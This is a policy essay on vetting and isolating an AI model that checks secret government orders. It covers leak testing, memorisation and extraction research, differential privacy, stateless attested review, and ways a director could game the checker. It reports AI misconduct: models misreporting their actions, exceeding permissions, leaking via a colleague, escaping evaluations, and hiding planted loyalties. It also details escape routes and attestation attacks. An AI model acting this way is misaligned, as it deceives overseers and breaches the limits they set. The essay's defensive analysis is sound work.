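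This rating concerns catastrophes, and exposing one informant would not count as one, so the rating does not show whether the AI can be trusted with secrets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the argument behind the rating, does claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A government worried that the AI is loyal to its developer would still want someone other than the developer to make the assessment.

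A newer model can be less trustworthy, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company shelved the model in late September 2026, ahead of a planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own testing. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was also better at finishing complex tasks.

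The improvement and the decline may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persisting when a task gets hard and staying within permissions. A checker needs some persistence, or it will give up on a long file. But if a directory is closed to it, it must ask for access rather than look for another way in.

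Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of test runs, against 6.3% for an earlier model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the tests in simulated networks, with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour.

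OpenAI at least caught the decline before release, as testing should. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate the cause and plans to use the same base model for future versions. OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Monitoring will miss some misconduct, so it cannot replace deciding carefully beforehand whether to grant access.

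### Cleared people leak too

Cleared officials sometimes leak secrets, on principle, for money or because a foreign service has recruited them. If governments accept that risk, there is a good argument against barring a checker just because it leaked once in a simulation, but the argument doesn't show that the checker is as safe as a cleared officer.

Comparing the 3.5% from the Atlas scenario with the share of cleared officials who leak in a year would be meaningless, because the researchers built the scenario to provoke a leak and most officials never find evidence of a cover-up. A fairer experiment would put experienced cleared officers through the same simulation, including the blocked email and the nervous colleague. Some of them would surely leak, and many people would admire them for it.

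The checker's risk should also be compared with the risk posed by whoever would otherwise do the job, such as a second inspector general reading the file. If no other person would read it, all of the checker's risk is additional.

Even if the AI checker and human readers leaked at the same rate, the risks would differ. Imagine 100 secrets, each with its own human reader who has a 1% chance of leaking it. On average one secret gets out, and the chance of losing all 100 is negligible. If one checker instead reads all 100 and has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it leak everything it reads, the average loss is still one secret, but there is a 1% chance of losing all 100 together. A government may reasonably fear that more, because losing an entire network of informants can be much worse than losing the same number of people one at a time over many years. Limiting how much each copy of the checker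 reads and what it can send out would reduce this difference.

### What a clearance decision should require

Applied literally, the rule that any doubt counts against the applicant would exclude every existing model. But the Security Executive Agent also lets officials grant access with an exception if suitable measures can manage a specific risk. A similar exception, limited to one model version, one kind of review and one set of protections, would suit a checker.

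The developer should hand over the training record, including who could alter the data or the model, and let outside auditors search the data itself. A developer may have sound commercial reasons to refuse, but refusing would deprive the auditors of one of their best sources of evidence.

The auditors should first show that they can detect hidden loyalties. A separate team could take 20 copies of the checker, train a loyalty to the director into ten of them, and hand over all 20 without saying which are which. If the auditors identify seven of the ten and wrongly flag one of the others, those results show roughly how far to trust their verdict on the real checker. This estimate would still be optimistic, because loyalties planted by quick retraining may be easier to find than those a patient adversary built in from the start.

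Tests for unauthorised disclosure need far more than 20 runs. A model that leaks in none of 20 runs could still have a true leak rate of nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a leak, and the result holds only for situations like those tested. Some of the test files should show real wrongdoing, and those runs should include an overseer who rejects the checker's concern and a colleague who offers to carry a message outside. Leaks through that colleague must be included in the count.

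The checker's own promise to keep secrets is close to worthless as evidence, since the *AuditBench* models had learned to deny their planted behaviours. A confession isn't conclusive either, because models tested with one honesty tool often admitted to faults they did not have. The human guidelines similarly forbid action against a person based solely on a technical reading of a polygraph.

### When to withdraw access

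Cleared people have duties to report on themselves, under a separate directive that appears in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* list of policies. A checker may not recognise its own flaw, so the duty to report has to fall on its developer and on the office that runs it. Each of these events should suspend access:

- Somebody changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools. The new version needs its own assessment, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows.
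- Any copy discloses protected information without permission or gets around an access limit, even in commercial use and even if no harm follows.
- Any copy gives a false account of its actions, or a verdict that its own reasoning contradicts.
- Investigators find tampering with the training data, or a hidden loyalty in a model that shares the checker's training.
- The developer changes hands, or a foreign government gains influence over someone who can alter the model.
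- A new auditing method finds a problem, or reveals that the earlier tests could not have found one.

When officials review misconduct by someone with a clearance, they consider whether the person reported it voluntarily and has since changed. A checker should not get the same credit for being retrained. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which safety training failed to remove hidden behaviours, and in some cases only concealed them better. A retrained checker should therefore be vetted again from the start, like a new applicant.

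Because every copy shares the flaw, a suspension has to cover all of them at once. The project would then have no checker, possibly in the middle of a crisis, unless it had already assessed a second model from a different developer.

A director who dislikes where a review is heading might also claim to doubt the checker's reliability. He should be able to report the concern, but the office that owns the checker's account should decide whether to act on it. If that office suspends the checker, the order should go to the second model or wait, so that the director gains nothing from a false alarm.

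## Keeping secrets out of the model's weights

A loyal checker could still give away a secret by accident if someone had trained it on that secret. A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. During training, software gives the model a passage, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. If the passage is the intelligence report about the eleven employees, these adjustments can leave parts of the report in the weights. Every copy of the trained model then contains those parts, including copies used by people who aren't allowed to see the report.

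When the model reads the report in a prompt, it reaches its verdict without changing its weights, so the next user gets the same weights. The computer holds temporary traces of the report in its memory and caches. These need their own protection, but an operator can erase them, whereas nobody has a dependable way to erase one report from the weights once a model has been trained on it.

### How researchers measure memorisation

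A model has memorised a text if someone can later recover the text from its weights. The standard test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and compares its continuation with the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain *s* directly after some passage *p* of *k* tokens, and the model reproduces *s* exactly when prompted with *p*. A token is a word or part of one, and the model must choose the most likely token at each step. For example, if the training data include a sentence giving someone's phone number, the tester types the words before the number and checks whether the model produces the right digits.

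This test resembles a realistic attack on a secret memo. Suppose the director gives the oversight board a copy of the intelligence report with the source's name blacked out. If the model had been trained on the full report, a board employee could type in the words before the gap, and the model might supply the name.

Carlini and colleagues tested models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They asked for continuations of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Within this family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but reproduced passages with many copies much more often. Longer prompts also made extraction more likely. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens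 of context and 65% when given 450.

Some of those completions could have been good guesses, so the researchers gave the same prompts to a similar model that had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the model that had trained on them. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the test set, so these percentages overstate how much of an ordinary training set a model memorises. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set.

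More recent work has recovered whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact next 50 tokens of a passage, and counted the passage as extracted if this was at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it may sound, because long exact matches are very unlikely by chance. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

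Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Their best runs on one Harry Potter book recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

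GPT-4.1's low figure may understate how much of the book the model had stored, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal limits what a user can get out, but the text may still be in the weights, and someone who stole a copy of them could try to extract it without any safeguards in the way.

Famous books are also a poor stand-in for a secret memo. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while a memo might enter the training data only once. But a leak from a memo can do damage with far fewer than 50 tokens. An informant's name might take up three, and a model that garbled every sentence of the memo could still produce it. A project that ran only the standard test could therefore miss the most dangerous leak.

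### Room for five million memos

A model with much else to learn may still have room for a two-page memo. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They count a text as memorised to the extent that having the model lets someone write the text down in fewer bits. Ordinary text would confuse the measurement, since a model can predict much of it from general knowledge of the language. So they trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and added more strings until the total stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

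For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 gigabits = 31.5 gigabytes.

A 1,000-word memo takes up about 6 kilobytes as plain text, so a model with 70 billion parameters would have room for roughly five million such memos. Each would need the capacity of about 13,000 parameters.

The exact figure is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 3,500. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on a different family of small models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate the large model would still hold about 7 gigabytes, enough for more than a million memos, so limited capacity alone will not keep a short memo out.

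The capacity figure also doesn't predict whether a model has stored a particular memo, because it limits only the total. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token, so it can have stored only a small fraction of its training data. Llama 3.1 70B also stored only some of its training data, but that included nearly all of one novel and much less of most others. According to Cooper and colleagues, nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

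How the memo enters training probably matters more than the size of the model. A memo that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave almost no trace. But developers often finish a model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples, and may go through that set several times. In the random-string experiments, models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. A few hundred past reviews, used to improve a checker, would also be a small dataset.

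### The Pentagon's plan

In early 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks had until then processed classified data but had not been trained on it. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a separate copy of each model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

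Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* explains that a model trained on thousands of battlefield assessments could give more accurate and detailed answers, including about past operations that the public has never heard of. It might also be better at spotting intelligence reports that don't look real, which would be very useful for checking orders against a charter.

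Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if several departments shared one model, its answers could expose secrets to people without the right clearance. The secrets would be unlikely to reach the public, since only the military would use these models. A document library can check who is asking before releasing a file, but a model's weights aren't divided into files, and everyone who uses the model uses all of them.

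For a checker, this could defeat the purpose of the review. Suppose the checker learned from the intelligence report, and the director's staff later used the same model to draft letters. The director could ask it what the inspector general's file contained, or who had complained about him.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who calls the choice "kind of a Catch-22" because a model with enough secret data "knows too much", while one without it can't do its job. The usual solution is retrieval, in which software looks up the relevant documents in a secure library and puts them in the model's prompt. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library of Iraq reports, so the software finds nothing if they ask about informants in China. Most of the people who recommend retrieval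 in the article sell it, but their reasoning is sound.

Harding's dilemma is also milder for a checker than for an analyst's assistant. An assistant may need to connect facts from thousands of reports, and a search can miss an important one. A checker needs the file on a single order, which someone can assemble and place in its prompt. It could still learn how intelligence reports work in general by training on invented reports or old ones that no longer need to be secret.

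It isn't clear how far the Pentagon has taken the plan. In September Vincent described new versions of commercial models tuned for government use, but these ran on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work.

### Training with differential privacy

If a government does want to train on secrets, differential privacy can limit what the model learns from any one of them. The idea is that adding or removing a single example should hardly change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one example, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

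Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including the intelligence report could make no outcome more than about 1.1 times as likely. Anyone studying the finished model would then have very little evidence that the report was ever there. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee means much less.

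To achieve this, the training software caps how far one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. Noise strong enough to hide one report also obscures some of what the model was supposed to learn. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such methods generally needed a lot of computation, learned slowly and produced poor models, despite recent progress. The methods may have improved since, but the damage to learning is bound to be worse for small training sets, because one report among 200 is much harder to hide than one among two million.

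Repetition also weakens the protection. If the same secret appears in 20 examples, the guarantee for all of them together uses 20 × ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor rises from 1.1 to about 7.4. Intelligence agencies often repeat information, so an informant's name might appear in a first report, its summaries and every later assessment that cites them. The developer would have to treat all documents about that informant as one example, which requires identifying all of them.

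Differential privacy can also conflict with the reason for training on secrets. It lets a model learn what many reports have in common but prevents it from learning what only one of them contains. That would suit a project that wanted its checker to recognise weak sourcing, but not an agency that wanted a model to remember last year's operation.

### Trying to make a model forget

If a model is accidentally trained on secrets, developers can try unlearning, which means adjusting the model so that it no longer produces certain information. Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Science News for its article *The U.S. government wants to go ‘all in’ on AI* that unlearning can make the model worse at other tasks and cannot guarantee that the information is gone. She also recommends a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs, though she doesn't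 regard that as a full solution either.

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. It may decline or say something vague when asked for the informant's name, but a differently worded question, or a little further training on a related subject, might bring the name back. Li gave no figure for how often this happens, and any figure would depend heavily on how hard somebody tried to recover the name.

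A project could measure the return rate for its own method. Testers would train a copy of the model on 200 unrelated invented facts, apply the unlearning method to all of them, and confirm that the model could no longer answer questions about them. They would then retrain it on 100 of the facts and ask about the other 100. If it now got 60 of those right, and a model that had never seen any of the facts got 5 right after the same retraining, most of the supposedly deleted information was still in the weights. (The numbers are invented, but the comparison with the second model is essential, since some questions are easy to guess.)

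Even a good result would apply only to that method of recovering the facts. After an accident, it is safer to discard the trained version and restore a copy of the weights from before the secret entered. This works only if someone kept such a copy and knows when the secret got in.

### How review records end up in training data

A checker may read a secret in its prompt, but no one may train any model on material from the review, including summaries and paraphrases. This also applies to smaller programs, such as the filters that screen a model's output. Well-meaning people will probably break the rule even though it is simple.

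Secrets are most likely to enter the model's weights through the review logs. A project has to keep these logs because an investigator may later need to know what the checker read and why it approved an order. A year later, an engineer who wants to improve the checker might find thousands of real reviews on a server and train the model on them. The logs may also repeat a secret many times. Chat software commonly sends the whole conversation to the model with every new message, so if the checker asks 30 questions about a report, a log of everything it received could contain about 30 copies. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, repetition in the training data made passages easier to extract from the model.

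Feedback can contain secrets even if the original file stays secure. Suppose the checker blocks the order about the eleven employees, and the inspector general marks this as a mistake, commenting that the checker overlooked a second source in the same embassy. Her comment contains a secret, and it may go into a database that nobody thought to classify.

A real case that the checker got wrong, paired with the right verdict, is valuable training data, but developers can usually teach the same lesson without the secrets. If the checker failed to notice that an order's secrecy had no end date, someone can write ten invented orders with the same flaw and train the model on those. The writer needs to change more than the names, because the dates and sequence of events might still identify the real case.

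Changing suppliers adds to the temptation to train secrets into the model's weights. Emil Michael wants the Pentagon to have several models available because, as he told Vincent and other reporters, the leading company changes every month and maybe every week. A project that replaced its checker that often would be under pressure to train each new model on its predecessor's reviews. If the secrets stay in a library instead, the new model can read what it needs on its first day, and the old model's weights contain no secrets when it is replaced.

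The supplier may also reuse the data. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Science News that some chatbot providers' policies allow them to train on what users type. A government contract can forbid this, but somebody should check that the supplier's systems comply.

An office outside the director's control could run these checks:

- Compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the checker's weights before and after every review. A change means that somebody has altered or replaced the model. An unchanged fingerprint doesn't rule out that somebody copied the logs for a later version.
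- Search the data for every planned training run for passages of, say, 25 words that also occur in review files. This finds excerpts but not paraphrases, so a cleared person should also read a sample.
- Put a random string of words in the margin of each secret file and test whether later models find it unusually predictable. If a new model ranks the planted string above 9,999 others generated in the same way, the odds of that happening by luck are 1 in 10,000.
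- Run the prefix test on each new version with both short and long prompts from the files, and run it on the version from before the review as well. Any improvement in the new version needs an explanation.
- Test whether the new version predicts the review files better than similar files that nobody could have used for training. In one of the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a test of this type was highly accurate at identifying training passages even though the model reproduced none of them. It works less well if the training set is very large.
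- Ask for facts as well as passages. If forty people could have been the source and the model keeps picking the right one, it doesn't matter that it cannot recite the report.
- Inspect the records of who has opened or copied the logs, and the supplier's settings for keeping and reusing data.

Several of these checks put parts of the secret into a prompt, so cleared staff have to run them under the same protections as a review. If a check shows that a model has learned from a secret file, the project should withdraw that version everywhere and classify every copy of its weights, including backups and any copy the supplier holds, at the same level as the file. The same applies to later models trained from that version.

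## Running the review in an isolated instance that keeps nothing

A checking AI that only reads a secret in its prompt doesn't store it in its weights, but the computer running the model copies the secret into main memory and into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. Copies can also end up in logs or in the files a computer saves when a program crashes. To remove these copies, a project can start a new instance of the checker for each review, called a reviewer instance, and erase everything the instance worked with once it has given a verdict. The checker is then stateless, meaning it keeps no information from one review to the next.

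This protects the intelligence report about the eleven employees fairly well. It also means the checker won't notice if the director submits the same order again tomorrow.

### Systems that already forget

Agencies already use retrieval systems on classified networks, and German reports that operators often set these to delete the questions and answers when each session ends. But whoever runs such a system can presumably change the setting. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on protecting the data that users send to AI models, points out that a provider controlling both the hardware and the software can read practically all of that data. If the director's staff ran the checker's machine, they could keep a copy of every review without telling anyone.

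Apple has tried to give up its own access to the data its servers process. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that they use a request only to answer it, keep nothing afterwards, and never let even its own administrators read it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that Apple may be able to keep this promise while the servers only run models, but probably couldn't if it also trained models there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a related system for Claude, in which data stay encrypted except while a server is processing them. Anthropic presented this as early research, not a product.

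*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the published design closest to a charter check. It proposes "trusted capable model environments", in which a model acts as a go-between for people who won't show each other their data. Everyone agrees beforehand on the model, its instructions, what may go in and what may come out. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data, but the business doesn't want the regulator to see its secrets. A model reads the business's code and may answer only YES or NO. A charter checker would do very nearly the same thing, with the director in place of the business and the oversight board in place of the regulator.

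Shumailov and colleagues require that the model retain nothing, that information move only along routes fixed in advance, and that the model be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They acknowledge that existing systems only partly meet these conditions. They describe the guarantees as "heuristic" because nobody can give the kind of proof for a model's reading of a document that a cryptographer can give for a cipher.

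In their one experiment, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether a colouring of a graph obeyed a simple rule. It was right 35% of the time and accepted only 14% of the valid colourings. A charter checker that performed this way would block most legitimate orders. Current models would surely do much better, but even this one was better at writing a program to do the check than at doing it directly. A project should therefore use ordinary software for any question with an exact answer, such as whether the board's chair received notice within 72 hours, and put the result in the file for the checker to read.

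*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype of this setup, built with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than a serious checker would need to be.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose the director submits the order about the eleven employees at six in the evening. The inspector general's office, which owns the checker's account, runs the review on a machine it uses for nothing else. No government appears to have published a procedure for such a review, so this one combines parts of the designs above.

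The office first restarts the machine to clear anything left from the last review, then loads the checker from read-only storage. Software computes a fingerprint of the weights, and the office compares it with that of the version the assessors approved. The office also has to fingerprint the standing instructions, the charter and every setting that could affect the verdict. Gloria Z (2026) reports in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that auditors of WhatsApp's private AI system found omissions of this kind to be a major source of vulnerabilities. One such setting might be the maximum length of the file. If it were not fingerprinted, someone could lower it unnoticed, and the checker might never see the last twenty pages of the intelligence report.

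Next the office starts the reviewer instance. The machine has no network connection, and the model has no tools, so it cannot search for documents, run programs or send messages. Before any secret arrives, the office turns off crash reports, stops the computer from moving data from memory to disk when memory runs short, and removes any means of logging in remotely. Apple left remote login and debugging tools off its servers because an administrator fixing a fault could copy private data by accident. As a last test, a short program on the machine tries to contact another computer. If it succeeds, the office stops the review and finds out why.

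Then the office loads the order and the secret rationale. The intelligence agency has encrypted its report, and a separate computer called a keyserver holds the decryption key. The keyserver releases that key only after a hardware attestation, which is a processor's cryptographically signed statement of what software it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as the software starts, and signs it with a signing key that the manufacturer has tied to that chip. The attestation also includes a random number the keyserver has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. If the fingerprint matches the approved software, the keyserver sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine can open.

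In the design Anthropic outlines, a small program called a loader is the only part of the model's server that handles decrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that everyone with a stake in the system be able to inspect such a program's source code. Each party can also compile the code itself and compare the result with the version in use, which would reveal a hidden addition. Anthropic is also exploring keyservers run by other parties. An intelligence agency could then run its own keyserver and know that its report would be decrypted only on an approved machine, which might make the agency more willing to share it.

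Loading the intelligence report leaves an encrypted copy on the machine's disk. Nobody can read that copy without the key, so the keyserver must not release the key again once the review ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit a keyserver's rules can in effect read whatever it protects, so neither the director nor his staff can have that power. The office also has to watch for prompt caching, a common way to save time by keeping the processed beginning of a prompt for reuse. Caching the charter is harmless because every review uses it, but caching the report would leave a copy for the next review, so the simplest rule is to turn caching off.

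As the model reads the prompt, it stores working data about every word, mostly in the accelerator's memory, and it may write many pages of reasoning. These pages can be more sensitive than the report, because the model may work out who the source is and write down the name. They should stay on the machine unless the charter requires a full record, in which case they should go only to the overseer, under seal. The director receives only the verdict, which could also reveal something.

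How long a review takes can reveal information too. Models produce text one piece at a time, so anyone who times the review can estimate how much the model wrote. The director might infer from a long delay that the checker had found something odd. Duddu and He prevent this kind of inference by having the model pad every answer to the same length, then removing the padding. A checking office could more simply release every verdict at a fixed time, say two hours after the review starts.

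A checker without tools cannot fetch a missing document, but it can request one on a standard form. The instance would then stop while a records officer looked for the document, and the office would start a new instance with the document added to the file. This is slow, and each request carries some information out of the machine, so the overseer should read it before anyone on the director's staff does. The alternative is to give the checker a search tool and a connection to the library, which makes the rest of this procedure harder to guarantee.

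After the verdict, the office erases the instance's working state. Deleting files is not enough, because the data often stay in place until something else overwrites them. Apple's servers encrypt their working disk with a random key that they replace at every restart, which makes the old contents unreadable. They also periodically replace the memory areas that handle requests, in case a fault has left something behind. Accelerators are harder to clear. Shumailov and colleagues reported in January 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that their memory was empty, so operators had to cut the power between uses. Newer chips may be better, but cutting the power takes a checking office only a few minutes.

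If the machine crashes during a review, the office should cut the power as usual, treat the order as not approved, and send no fault report to the manufacturer. The office also can't send a failed disk or accelerator back for repair, because nobody can be sure what is on it. To test its erasure procedure, the office can run a review on an invented file that contains a random string of words, erase the machine using that procedure, and then search it for the string.

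Finally, the office records that the review took place. Here statelessness conflicts with accountability. *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a contractor's article in Federal News Network, recommends that agencies log who asked each question, which model answered, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. An investigator looking into a purge two years later would want all of that and the model's reasoning. But a complete log would recreate the collection of secrets that the erasure was meant to prevent.

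Fingerprints offer a partial solution. In the prototype by Duddu and He, the machine signs a statement of roughly this form:

signature on [fingerprint of (instructions, input, weights, output), fresh random number].

The office can keep this statement without keeping the intelligence report. An investigator who later obtains the report from the agency can confirm that it is the same file, load the same model and run the review again. The second run may not match the first word for word, because small differences in hardware or timing can change what a model writes. But if ten new runs all reject an order that the original instance approved, the investigator has good reason to ask what happened during the original review. This works only if the agency still has the report, so the overseer should hold an encrypted copy and someone else should hold the key.

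### If the director owns the building

Hardware attestation was developed mainly for people who rent computers from a company they don't entirely trust. It protects their data from other software on the machine, including software the company's administrators control. It offers much less protection against someone who can open the machine.

In 2025, several research teams showed that a person with physical access could defeat these protections by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the latest of these attacks works on its newer server processors, and says that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protections. SecurityWeek reports that AMD, the other main maker of such processors, takes the same position. The researchers behind the latest attack said it also breaks hardware attestation for Nvidia's accelerators,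 which relies on the processors they attacked.

A cloud company has guards, locked cages and a reputation to lose, so its customers may reasonably accept the risk. But the guards around a charter-checking AI may work for the person it is reviewing. If the machine is in the project's own data centre, the director can send in a technician and have the visit removed from the access records.

The director would gain little from reading the secret rationale if he had supplied it himself. He would gain more from documents the checker had obtained elsewhere, such as the agency's file on its source or a complaint from one of the eleven employees. The greatest danger is a forged hardware attestation. With one, the director could run a modified checker that approved everything and still produce a signed statement that the authorized version had done the work. The acting AI would then receive what looked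 like a valid approval.

Several measures could help, though all of them depend on people as well as chips. The most useful is probably to put the machine in a building that belongs to the inspector general or another office outside the director's control. Apple photographs its servers' components in high resolution before sealing the servers, fits switches that detect tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the inspection after delivery. For servers that Google now runs on Apple's behalf, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple doesn't rely on the processors' protections alone. If a compromised component could be used to steal user data, hardware from at least two independent manufacturers must support the software's attestation, so anyone forging a hardware attestation would have to defeat both manufacturers' products. A permanent ledger also lists every machine in the fleet.

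One of Apple's defences would not work for a checker. Apple hides which user sent a request and spreads requests across many servers, so an attacker who has broken into one server cannot choose whose data passes through it. A government project might have only one machine and two reviews a week, and the director knows when he has submitted an order. A checking office could keep four machines in different buildings and choose one at random after the order arrives. The director would then have to tamper with all four to be sure of success, though tampering with one would still give him a 25% chance.

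Gloria Z raises a separate objection to relying on hardware attestation. The owner of a machine can run an approved program in one protected area and a different program in another, and neither can see the other. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what a data centre may do, but it matters less for a checker, because the acting AI accepts only approvals signed by the vetted program, and a second program would not have the signing key.

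She also stresses that whoever controls the manufacturer's keys can, in principle, certify a false statement about any software. A project director is unlikely to have that power. A head of government might be able to pressure a manufacturer in the same country, so the two manufacturers should probably be in different countries for orders from that level.

### Agents that got out

Isolation has failed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the research organisation METR reported in August. At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

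These failures should make anyone doubt a supplier's assurance that a system is sealed. Anthropic writes that its engineers have put the most effort into containment, which means limiting what an AI agent can do instead of supervising what it does, and that many of its most surprising security failures occurred there. Supervision isn't obviously safer, since users of Anthropic's coding tool approved about 93% of the actions it asked permission to take, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

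However, a checker needs far less freedom than the agents in these incidents. An agent in a cybersecurity evaluation has to run programs, explore a network and look for weaknesses. Those abilities are most of what it would need to escape, so the people containing it have to block every unwanted use of them. The checker only reads and writes text. If no program on the machine acts on what it writes, even a detailed description of an attack will do nothing.

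The remaining ways out are narrower. Somebody may leave a cable connected, so the office tests for a connection before every review. A specially prepared document could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it and take over the machine, so the office should first convert every file to plain text on a separate computer. The checker could also persuade a person to carry a message, as Atlas did with its nervous colleague in the simulation by Lynch et al. Restricting the checker's words to a standard form, and having two people read anything longer, would make this harder.

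Each additional tool makes the checker more like an agent, even when it improves some verdicts. A project will be tempted to add a document search, then a calculator that runs code, then a link to the personnel system for looking up when someone joined. The office should instead have ordinary software or a clerk do this work outside the machine and add the results to the file.

### A plan split into harmless orders

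A stateless checker judges each order as if it were the first. The director could therefore replace the order about the eleven employees with a series of smaller ones. On Monday he suspends one employee's account because her security training is out of date. On Thursday he has a second employee's files copied during a routine change of laptop. The following week he moves the two people who work for the oversight board to a different computer system, where they wait a month for access. A separate order changes the board's reports from weekly to quarterly. After six weeks he has done everything the original order would have done, and no reviewer instance has reviewed more than one small administrative decision.

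Most of these orders wouldn't need a secret rationale, so they might never reach the checker. A human official would have a better chance of noticing a pattern, because she might remember that this was the third suspension in a month or hear colleagues complain about it. An AI that starts afresh each time can't do either, however capable it is.

Simple counting would catch some of this. Ordinary software can track how many people have lost access in the past 90 days, and how many of them work for the board or have recently complained about the director. If the total passes the charter's threshold, the next order and all the orders that led up to it go to a full review. The director may learn the threshold and stay just under it, but doing so would still slow him down. Changes to the board's own access or reports should always go to review, because few honest plans require many such changes.

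The office could also hold a monthly review in which a new instance reads every order from the past quarter and looks for patterns. This reduces the benefit of statelessness, since one instance would see many secrets at once and a single failure could expose them all. Showing the instance only the orders, without the secret rationales, would limit the damage and probably still reveal patterns, such as orders that repeatedly take something away from the same eleven people.

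### An order that comes back until it passes

The director can also keep submitting a bad order until an instance makes a mistake. Suppose an illegitimate order has a 15% chance of passing any one review, and each review's errors are independent of the others. The chance that it passes at least one of five reviews is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 55.6%.

A checker that blocks 85% of bad orders would look respectable in a test report, but a director who tries ten times would have about an 80% chance of getting a bad order through. The checker would offer little protection against a patient director if nobody counts the failed attempts.

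The independence assumption is too pessimistic if he resubmits an identical file. Every instance runs the same model, so if one notices a weakness in the report, others probably will too. In the extreme case, the checker always passes the same 15% of illegitimate orders and always blocks the rest, so trying again achieves nothing. The truth is probably in between. For example, half of all illegitimate orders might pass 28% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, which still averages 15%. Five tries would then get about 45% of illegitimate orders through.

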